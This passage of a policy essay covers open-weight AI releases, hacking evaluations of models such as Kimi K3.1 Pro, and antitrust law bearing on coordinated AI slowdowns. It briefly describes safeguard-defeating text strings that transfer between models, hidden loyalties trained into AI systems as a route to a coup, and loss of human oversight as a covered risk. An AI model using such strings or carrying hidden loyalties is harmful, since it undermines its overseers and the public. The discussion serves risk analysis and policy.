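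Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds other software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download one. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. They do not claim that such changes are painless. In the early years of the internet, for example, 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines.

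Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, reaches a similar conclusion in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) by distinguishing two kinds of policy target. A policy with a frontier target covers whatever the best models can do at the time, so it can focus on the few companies with enormous computing clusters. A policy with a fixed-capability target aims to keep one ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, away from everyone who might misuse it. The cost of that ability falls every year, so enforcing the policy means watching more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less uranium each year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land became a suspect because of the traces of uranium in the soil.

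Toner proposes using the time between the first clear forecast of a dangerous ability and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer". During that time, governments and companies could train the operators of power grids, build the best models into widely used security software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Forecasting an ability earlier or delaying its spread lengthens the buffer.

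How long the buffer lasts depends heavily on whether someone publishes weights. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. But a small group benefits only if someone else has trained a compact model and the group can get a copy. Training one from scratch stays expensive for much longer. If the cost of matching a given capability halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimates, a capability that costs $1 billion to train today will take almost seven years to fall to about $1 million. Without published or stolen weights, attackers with little money would have to wait years rather than months. But one publisher anywhere is enough to end that wait, and several Chinese companies publish their weights.

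Resilience also depends on governments doing many ordinary things well. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government is bad at this, and that schools, hospitals and small agencies remain poorly defended. Toner admits that if several new threats arrive within a few years, "I don't particularly like our chances", and does not expect adaptation to work against loss of control. They reply that a control lasting a few months does not remove the need for defences, because the ability will still arrive. This is a convincing case for building defences, but it does not show that access should be open in the meantime. Toner favours keeping new frontier models private for a while. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise presents adaptation as a complement to restrictions.

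### One flaw in every copy

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The failure spread so far because so many organisations ran the same software, a condition engineers call monoculture. If most businesses used the same AI model, an attacker who found a phrase that made the model ignore its instructions could use that phrase against all of them.

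Spreading use across several models makes a total failure much less likely, though partial failures become more common. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of failing badly in a given year. If everyone uses the same model, there is a 10% chance that it fails for everyone. If five independently built models share the market equally, the chance that at least one fails is 41%, but the chance that all five fail in the same year is one in 100,000.

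This trade-off works well for hospitals' booking systems, because hospitals with a working system can help the others. It works very badly if failure means giving a terrorist usable instructions for making a pathogen, since the terrorist needs only one of the five models to fail. The risk of monoculture is therefore a good argument for competition where people depend on AI to keep services running, but not where a single misuse could cause a catastrophe.

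Open weights do not guarantee variety. Cursor and Thinking Machines both built products on Kimi K2.5, so a hidden fault in that model could reach the customers of both. The model's developer cannot repair the two companies' copies, whereas the owner of a closed model can fix it for every customer. Even separately built models can share weaknesses. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found that strings of text designed to defeat the safeguards of open models often worked on closed ones too.

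Companies that run their own copies of a model avoid the risk that someone else will switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. But every copy of the same weights has the same flaws, so customers need models from several independent developers to protect against them.

### Who commands the strongest AI

Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, who may refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by doing these people's work. They describe three routes. A leader could replace staff with AI systems openly loyal to them, someone could train hidden loyalties into systems that others then rely on, or a small group could gain exclusive access to AI abilities far beyond anyone else's. Restricting frontier development to a few firms makes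 exclusive access more likely, because a plotter would have fewer people to persuade or coerce.

Officials who supervise those firms can also abuse their position. Kapoor and Narayanan call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before any harm occurs, burdens people other than the wrongdoers and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The export-control letter that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 meets all three criteria. Kapoor and Narayanan do not oppose every control, and they regard voluntary tests before release and export controls on chips as fairly modest. They worry that a government serious about non-proliferation would have to go further each year, until it decided what companies and researchers may publish.

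Publishing weights would do less to equalise power than this suggests. A company or an army with its own data centres can run millions of copies of a model, while a newspaper can run perhaps a handful. The developer of the strongest model may also be using it internally without having told anyone. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing access among several institutions, setting rules for how governments and companies use AI, and auditing models for hidden loyalties. A legislature could require all of this without any model's weights becoming public.

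The owner of a hosted model can withdraw access to it, though, and a leader preparing to seize power would have good reason to cut off courts and journalists. With an open model, courts and journalists could keep working on their own computers, but their model might be months behind the leader's, which could matter a great deal in a crisis that lasts a few days. The danger of a coup is a strong argument against having a single developer or secret government project, and a weaker argument for open weights as a fallback.

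### What a release adds

An open-weight release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the harm people could do with the model that they could not already do without it. A model that explains how to obtain a virus, for example, adds little risk if a library book explains it equally well. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, sets out a test for marginal risk. An assessor specifies a threat, then establishes how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences work. The assessor then looks for evidence of what open models add to the threat and considers how hard it would be to defend against the addition, stating all assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to earlier studies of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found that the research was mostly too incomplete to establish the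 marginal risk.

The result depends on what each model is compared with. Suppose each new open model makes attacks 5% more frequent than they were before its release. Each release looks harmless compared with the last, but ten of them raise the number of attacks by 63%. An assessor can avoid this by comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date, although that would mean blaming the latest developer for risks that earlier ones created.

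The comparison also depends on whether a criminal can get round the filters on closed models. If they can, they gain little from an equally capable open model, but otherwise they may gain a great deal.

### Hacking: from Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into attacks. "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The closed models' average ExploitBench score comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

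| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Leading closed American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average progress in the 32-step attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Attacks completed in ten attempts | – | 1 | Up to 7 |

Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome on ExploitBench, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The leading closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, but the testers had switched off their safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. By this measure, Kimi K3 added nothing for someone who could already use the closed models without safeguards, but it gave people who could not get past those safeguards a moderately better tool than GLM-5.2.

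Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a harder case. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports Moonshot's account of how it tried to limit the danger. The company found that general training had made the model better at hacking, and removed security-related material from two stages of training. In an internal test of writing attacks, the release version solved 81.0% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without this precaution. Moonshot also stated a rule that resembles the marginal-risk test. It does not want open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability, and said that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

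AISI later tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on new simulated networks and found that it performed about as well as Mythos 5. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on the easiest network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. These results show that Kimi can complete the attack, though ten attempts are too few to show which model is better. A successful attack cost about $42. The networks had no human defenders, so the results do not show that either model could break into a well-protected company.

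This does not prove that Moonshot broke its rule, because Anthropic never sold Mythos 5 to the general public and other closed models may have been ahead. The week before it published Kimi's results, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra completed the hardest network, which neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 could complete. But the rule itself is weak. A closed model on public sale has filters, and its developer can ban customers who misuse it. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and nobody can cut off a user who runs it at home.

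Whether the release passes the marginal-risk test therefore depends on how skilled the attackers are. A skilled group that already gets past closed models' filters gains mainly privacy. But CyberScoop's *Microsoft, tech companies throw weight behind spread of open-source AI* reports a warning from security experts that widely available AI will especially help low-level criminals, who used to lack the skill for serious attacks. For these criminals, the relevant comparison is with the best earlier open model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is much better than Kimi K3. The release therefore probably increased the risk from unskilled attackers. The tests do not measure how many attacks will follow, or how many flaws defenders will find with the same model.

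### Biology: missing measurements

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill as well as a model's advice, and that governments can tighten controls on materials whether or not anyone uses AI. But practical skill may no longer be much of an obstacle. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, frontier models outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, as well as at writing protocols and answering open-ended questions.

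The same report puts open models four to eight months behind closed ones in general ability. If the gap is similar in biology, the best open models have probably reached this level by now. But the tests of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro described above concern hacking, and AISI cautions against using its comparison to judge other abilities.

A useful experiment would compare how far novices get with harmless laboratory tasks when some have an open model with its safeguards removed and others have only the internet and a filtered closed model. Toner notes that leading companies have begun to run such trials on their own models. Without similar results for the open models of 2026, their marginal risk in biology is unknown, and it would be a mistake to assume it is small.

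Misuse would also be harder to detect. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that models running on local hardware make it impossible to monitor users who seek help with weapons. Without monitoring, an assessor has one fewer defence to count, though this argument does not measure what such users can achieve.

### The letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter asking American policymakers to support open-weight models. The letter, in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), makes arguments similar to several of those above. It warns that a few closed models would create "single points of failure", and says that outsiders can find and repair faults in open ones. It asks the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared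 datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions". It also defends distillation as a normal technique, but accepts that the law should deal with unlawful copying from closed models.

The signatories acknowledge that a developer loses control of published weights. They still argue that openness is safer, mainly by comparing open models with open-source software, and they give no test results. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a programmer who finds a mistake in open-source code can often see how to correct it, but nobody can find a model's faults by reading its billions of weights. Also, an old version of a program mainly endangers those who still use it, while an old model with no safeguards endangers other people, and attackers have good reason to keep it.

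Many of the signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Shepard (2026) notes in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that wider use of open models could increase sales of Nvidia's chips. Microsoft rents out the computers that run these models, and hosting companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI depend on the models for much of their business. Firms that buy AI, such as Uber and Zendesk, would like more suppliers and lower prices.

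Closed developers have the opposite interest. On the day of publication, Constantin (2026) observed in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed the letter and would gain most from a crackdown. By 3 August, the letter had more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic. OpenAI's signature is the more surprising because its head of strategic futures, Dean W. Ball, had written that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. But signing was easy, because the letter does not oblige anyone to publish a model.

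Moonshot had its own practical reasons for publishing the weights of Kimi K3. Three days after unveiling the model, it stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. Open weights let other companies serve the customers it could not. Moonshot kept some control over that business through its licence. According to the text quoted in Willison (2026), a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million in any 12 months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially.

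This makes the number of signatures weak evidence about safety, but it doesn't make the letter's arguments wrong. The companies that warn against open weights are no more impartial than the signatories.

### Washington and Beijing

American policy has favoured open models in principle. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a supportive environment for them, partly so that other countries would build on American models instead of Chinese ones. In July 2026 the administration announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house to coordinate repairs of flaws that AI discovers, and a senior official said that supporting the maintainers of open-source tools was a big part of it. But CyberScoop also relays reports that the administration was considering an order to restrict American access to Chinese open models. Such an order would do little against criminals, who could ignore it or download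 the models abroad. It would mainly affect law-abiding American businesses, which would lose some of their cheapest alternatives to the closed developers.

China's State Council promoted open-source AI in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) advertised Kimi K3 as a local achievement. The US and Chinese governments discuss open models largely as a way to compete with each other, so either could reverse its policy for reasons unrelated to safety.

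### A mistake nobody can undo

A government or developer that wrongly restricts a safe model can reverse the decision later, but if a developer wrongly publishes a dangerous one, the copies remain. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". Irreversibility is the most serious problem for open release as a safety policy, because judgements made on the day of release tend to miss some of the danger. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate the capabilities of open models, since it did not try every way of improving their performance. Toner worries that someone may later discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

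Released weights cannot be recalled, but the danger they pose is not always permanent. Once everyone has patched a software flaw, an old model's ability to exploit it is useless, though defences in biology take far longer to develop. Restraint by one developer also achieves little if another releases a similar model a month later. Concentration can be irreversible too, because a group that used exclusive access to AI to seize power would be unlikely to give up that power.

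The signatories of the July letter want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which in effect puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict a model. That is reasonable for harms that people can observe and correct. But if a single mistake could start an epidemic, a developer should have to show that a model is safe before publishing it, because evidence of harm would come too late.

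At present, the evidence can arrive late even when testers work quickly. The two governments' institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service from 24 October and published the weights 11 days later, on 4 November. On 8 December, AISI reported that the model matched Mythos 5, but by then anyone had been able to download it for almost five weeks.

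## How safety rules and safety agreements can protect incumbents

A developer that must show a model is safe before publishing it has to pay for tests, security and lawyers. Large companies can afford these more easily than small ones, so a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe can also reduce competition. Agreements between companies to slow down could do the same. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce are usually trying to raise prices, and American antitrust law makes little allowance for those with better reasons.

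### What a fixed cost does to a small company

Suppose a safety law makes every AI developer spend $5 million a year on tests, records and security. For a company with annual revenue of $17 billion, the amount Anthropic took in during one quarter of 2026, that is about 0.03% of revenue. For a start-up with revenue of $50 million, it is 10%. If the start-up had been making an 8% profit, or $4 million, it would now lose $1 million a year.

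The start-up cannot easily pass the cost on. If it raised its prices, customers could go to the large company, whose costs have hardly changed. The start-up may close, and others may never open.

Economists call this raising rivals' costs, a term that Steven Salop and David Scheffman introduced in 1983. A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more. Suppose the large company keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of sales after paying its running costs. It would recover the $5 million the rule costs it by gaining $12.5 million in sales, a quarter of what the start-up sold. Driving the start-up out by selling below cost would probably be far more expensive, because the large company would lose money on all its existing customers too.

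The strategy is less attractive when several large companies share the market. Four of them would pay $20 million in total and would need $50 million in extra sales to recover it, so they would have to take all of the start-up's sales just to break even. They would profit only if the rule removed several small competitors or discouraged future ones. Lawmakers can prevent most of the damage by exempting small companies.

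### Thresholds in three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has two thresholds. A company counts as a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. That much computing would take a chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second about 70 million hours, and would cost about $140 million if the chip rents for $2 an hour. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

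Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and respect whistleblower protections. Large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments. Only large developers face the law's fines for failing to publish or report, which can reach $1 million per violation.

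New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and puts its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They must register with the state, publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

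If the threshold is $500 million in revenue, the start-up in the $5 million example, with revenue of $50 million, is exempt from the large developers' duties. A company that has just passed the threshold pays 1% of its revenue, which is a nuisance but gives it little reason to stay small.

The thresholds also have weaknesses. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue avoids the heavier duties, however dangerous its models are. Computing also gets cheaper. If its price halved every two years, the $140 million training run would cost $35 million after four years, and companies that lawmakers did not intend to cover would become frontier developers. SB 53 addresses this by requiring a state department to recommend changes to the definitions every year. Illinois's audits could be harder on a growing company than on an established one, because few organisations can evaluate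 a frontier model and the largest developers already work with them. Big customers may also demand the same paperwork from suppliers of every size.

### The charge of capture

David Sacks is right that big laboratories can absorb fixed costs, but his objection does not apply to these three laws. He was attacking the federal legislation that Amodei outlined in November, whose effect on small companies would depend on the threshold Congress chose. Joe Lonsdale's warning that safety rules will produce an oligopoly is somewhat more credible because he holds a stake in Anthropic and might profit from that outcome. But it is a prediction, and as a venture investor he may also own companies that would have to buy from the oligopoly.

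By September, the laboratories had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the administration thought they wanted to keep competitors out. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) opens with a demand that the laboratories stop pretending antitrust law must be suspended so they can "form a cartel". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption.

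Companies that ask for both a safety agreement and a law may believe the danger is close and want an agreement now because a law will take years. But a cartel would also want both, because a law can bind newcomers that haven't signed the agreement.

Many people who fear a catastrophe have little to gain from the companies' success. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. His fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, signed an open letter that year asking laboratories to pause for six months. In September 2026 the sponsors of the three state laws wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Insiders' interests are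 harder to judge. Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in 2024, saying that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", but he soon joined Anthropic, a rival developer.

A company that hopes to profit from a safety rule can also be right about the danger. In 2009 Philip Morris, the biggest American cigarette maker, supported a law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco. Rivals complained that limits on advertising would protect Philip Morris's lead, since smokers already knew its brands. They may have been right, but cigarettes were still killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year.

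A commercial motive is therefore a reason to examine the remedy closely, especially whom it exempts. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, although the law puts its heaviest duties on Anthropic and spares smaller developers. A company trying to crush start-ups would have wanted the heavier duties to fall on them. Companies can also capture a law by weakening it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul secured a reduction to $1 million after technology companies lobbied against the bill.

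### Why a joint slowdown looks like a cartel

Competitors who agree to sell less can raise prices as a monopolist does. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, therefore prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, so the defendants get no chance to justify them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause this way, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

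A court might still choose the rule of reason. Felstead quotes a passage hostile to output limits from NCAA v. Board of Regents, the Supreme Court's 1984 decision on televised college football. The Court applied the rule of reason because college teams cannot play one another without agreeing on some rules, but it still struck down the limits. AI companies can build models without any such agreement, so they have a weaker claim to the rule of reason.

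Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an engineering association defended its ethical rule against competing on price by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public. Defendants can therefore argue that their agreement helps competition, but not that competition itself is harmful. A laboratory defending a pause would have to make an argument similar to the engineers'. A joint safety test is easier to defend, because it helps customers compare products.

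Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient about frontier AI, since the dangers are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers still have to consider the risk of losing, because a successful plaintiff collects three times the damage, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve of the pause.

The suspicion has some historical basis. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing equipment to reduce exhaust pollution. They settled that year and promised to stop. An AI pause has a much better justification, because it would hold back the dangerous product while leaving research on safeguards free to continue. But the carmakers could save money on research if their rivals also held back, and AI companies could save far more. If OpenAI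 and its rivals all halved their 2025 research budgets, OpenAI alone would save over $9 billion a year without falling behind them.

At first, outsiders might not be able to tell a pause for safety from a cartel formed to save on research. They should eventually be able to tell from the companies' accounts, because a company that pauses for safety should move staff and computing power into safety research, while a cartel would keep the savings. A cartel would also have trouble lasting, because competitors that are behind and outside it would keep catching up and forcing prices down, unless a law restrained them too.

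### From a voluntary pause to a binding one

Felstead examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a dangerous result at one company stops work at several.

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop working on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the danger and try to reduce it.
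5. Work resumes when the models meet set safety thresholds.

Companies could commit themselves to these steps in different ways, and the legal risk depends on which they choose.

| Arrangement | What makes a company pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Its own judgement and public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | A separate contract with an auditor that tests every company's models | Moderate, because one company's failure still stops another's work |
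| Formal agreement | A promise to its competitors | High, because a court may find it illegal per se |
| Legal requirement | A statute | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

A voluntary pause is the legally safest option and probably the least effective, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause drew tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused. Anthropic has since said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It has also said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes.

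A contract to pause development would be excellent evidence for a plaintiff, who has to prove that an agreement exists. It would also document the terms, such as admitting inspectors so that competitors know a company has stopped, telling them when a model fails a test, and accepting a penalty for restarting early. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can keep to a slower pace without a contract if each soon sees what the other is doing. Real companies would probably need one, because they cannot inspect one another's unreleased models without permission.

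In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before it does. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that a decision by OpenAI alone to stop competing would probably be lawful. But OpenAI can hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and the charter leaves the details to be settled case by case. Settling them with the rival might turn the promise into an unlawful agreement to limit output. The clause is also so vague that OpenAI may never have to act on it.

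Bores and colleagues, who sponsored the state laws, asked for the riskiest arrangement. They want the laboratories to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the laboratories negotiate jointly and outsiders can verify. A statement by five legislators does not protect the laboratories from federal antitrust law. A state can provide that protection, but only by clearly adopting a policy that displaces competition and actively supervising the companies that carry it out.

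### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, four paying users filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California, as TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026) reports. They accuse the companies of agreeing to slow AI development, which they say reduced the value of their subscriptions.

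The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Of these, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) highlights Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Amodei's remark could help the plaintiffs by showing that the companies knew of the legal problem. It could also help the defence, because a person can say that coordination needs a waiver without having begun to coordinate. Altman may have meant that OpenAI would slow down on its own, which it is free to do.

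American courts do not infer a conspiracy merely because competitors behave alike. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected a complaint that did little more than describe similar behaviour by telephone companies. The plaintiffs in Buist can also point out that the four biggest laboratories took less than nine hours to endorse Amodei's call for a slower pace. But the laboratories could endorse the idea without promising to carry it out. The pauses that followed look like separate decisions, since OpenAI and Anthropic announced them about two months apart and for different reasons.

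Proving the damage would also be difficult, because nobody knows which models customers would have received without a slowdown. Still, if 20 million subscribers each lost $1 of value a month for a year, the damage would be $240 million, and the companies would owe $720 million after trebling. Any one company could have to pay the whole amount, which gives a small developer a strong reason to stay out of a safety agreement with much larger companies.

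The plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Such an objection would have had little chance, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may lobby together for a law, even one that hurts their rivals. Antitrust law can therefore stop companies from privately agreeing to slow down, but not from campaigning for a statute that keeps newcomers out.

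### The White House accord

Eleven days after the lawsuit, the heads of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House that avoids the subject of speed. President Trump signed it too, along with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* describes a one-page document that asks each company for four controls:

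- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering hacking, biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies had already adopted or promised some of its measures. Under the accord, the controls could later become law.

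The accord carries little antitrust risk because each company promises to supervise itself and none promises to build less or later. Trump's signature would not have protected an agreement to slow development, because only Congress can grant an exemption from the Sherman Act. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to support its price, even though they said federal officials had encouraged them.

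The accord costs its signatories very little and applies only to them. That could change if Congress made the four controls law without exempting small companies. A start-up with three directors and twenty engineers would need an outside auditor, an independent board committee and a team to check its own controls. The $5 million example would then be realistic, and companies that already had all four controls would have an advantage.

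### Who sets the industry's standards

The industry's main safety body is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It organises exchanges of information about risks. Neither Musk's company nor any start-up is a member, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

A body with such a membership could write safety standards that suit its members. This can happen even when outsiders can join, as an older case shows. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its model code, which many American cities and states adopt as law. Makers of steel pipes recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against the change. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastics manufacturer sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled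 that the steel companies could not escape antitrust liability by calling their scheme lobbying. Plastic pipes raised real questions about toxic fumes in a fire, which gave the steel makers a respectable pretext for opposing them.

To reduce the risk of protecting incumbents, an AI standards body could admit small developers and customers, limit the votes of any group with a shared commercial interest, and publish the evidence for each standard. The risk is greatest when a standard requires a method that only large companies use. If the standard instead sets a required result, such as a maximum failure rate for a model's safeguards in a test, a small company with a cheaper method can still qualify.

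### The Banks–Schiff bill

On 23 July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act together with two members of the House. Just Security sets out the case for the bill in an article whose writers advised its sponsors. It would protect companies that share information, help one another or jointly delay a model in order to deal with six kinds of risk:

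- theft, distillation or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that threatens national security
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- certain serious risks to critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee an AI system or switch it off
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
- weaknesses that let outsiders gain access and cause one of them, or that one of the four countries exploits

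A company that relied on the bill in court would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and solely to reduce a covered risk. It would need internal controls on its use of competitors' information. It would also have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay, and the department could ask a court to stop anything that broke the antitrust laws. A court could also stop a well-meant plan that was likely to make the risk worse.

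The exclusive-purpose test may be too strict to reassure companies. A company that saved billions by pausing research would have to show that the money had played no part in its decision, so its lawyers might still advise against a pause. But the Justice Department is only notified of a delay and cannot refuse permission, so officials who lacked the expertise to judge the danger might let a harmful agreement go ahead.

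The provisions on distillation could do the most for incumbents. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to 4 to 6 months. He said antitrust worries had kept the Forum's members from even discussing how to counter distillation. Under the bill, they could share signs of suspicious use, such as account details and patterns of requests. They could also jointly limit the first release of their models, so that a Chinese company refused by one could not turn to another.

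This would probably delay the spread of dangerous abilities, but it would also delay the cheap open-weight models that put pressure on the leaders' prices. The bill covers only distillation by the four named countries, so it would not protect American laboratories that jointly refused to serve an American start-up. But a shared list of suspicious accounts could contain mistakes, and a customer that every laboratory refused would need a way to appeal.

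### Guidance, safe harbours and a broad exemption

Without a new law, companies can ask the antitrust agencies for guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, with Ferguson dissenting, which left companies less certain what the agencies would tolerate. In 2026 the agencies held a joint public inquiry on new guidelines, and several research organisations, including RAND and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, asked that the guidelines cover AI security. The agencies could use new guidelines to state when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason.

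Guidance would not have prevented Buist v. Anthropic, because it does not bind private plaintiffs or the states. Cybersecurity offers a precedent for legislation. In April 2014 the two agencies announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about threats, but companies remained nervous. Congress passed a law in December 2015 stating that such sharing does not violate antitrust law. The law came 20 months after the announcement, several times as long as open-weight models now take to catch up with closed ones.

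Felstead suggests amending another statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. It requires courts to judge joint research by the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to plaintiffs' actual losses, which would reduce the $720 million in the earlier example to $240 million. But these protections don't cover agreements to limit output. Felstead would add a narrow exception for limits linked to a demonstrated danger, with an expiry date and outside review. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) had already argued that antitrust policy could allow safety work without giving up its core principles.

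| Remedy | Who decides to slow down | Protection from private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
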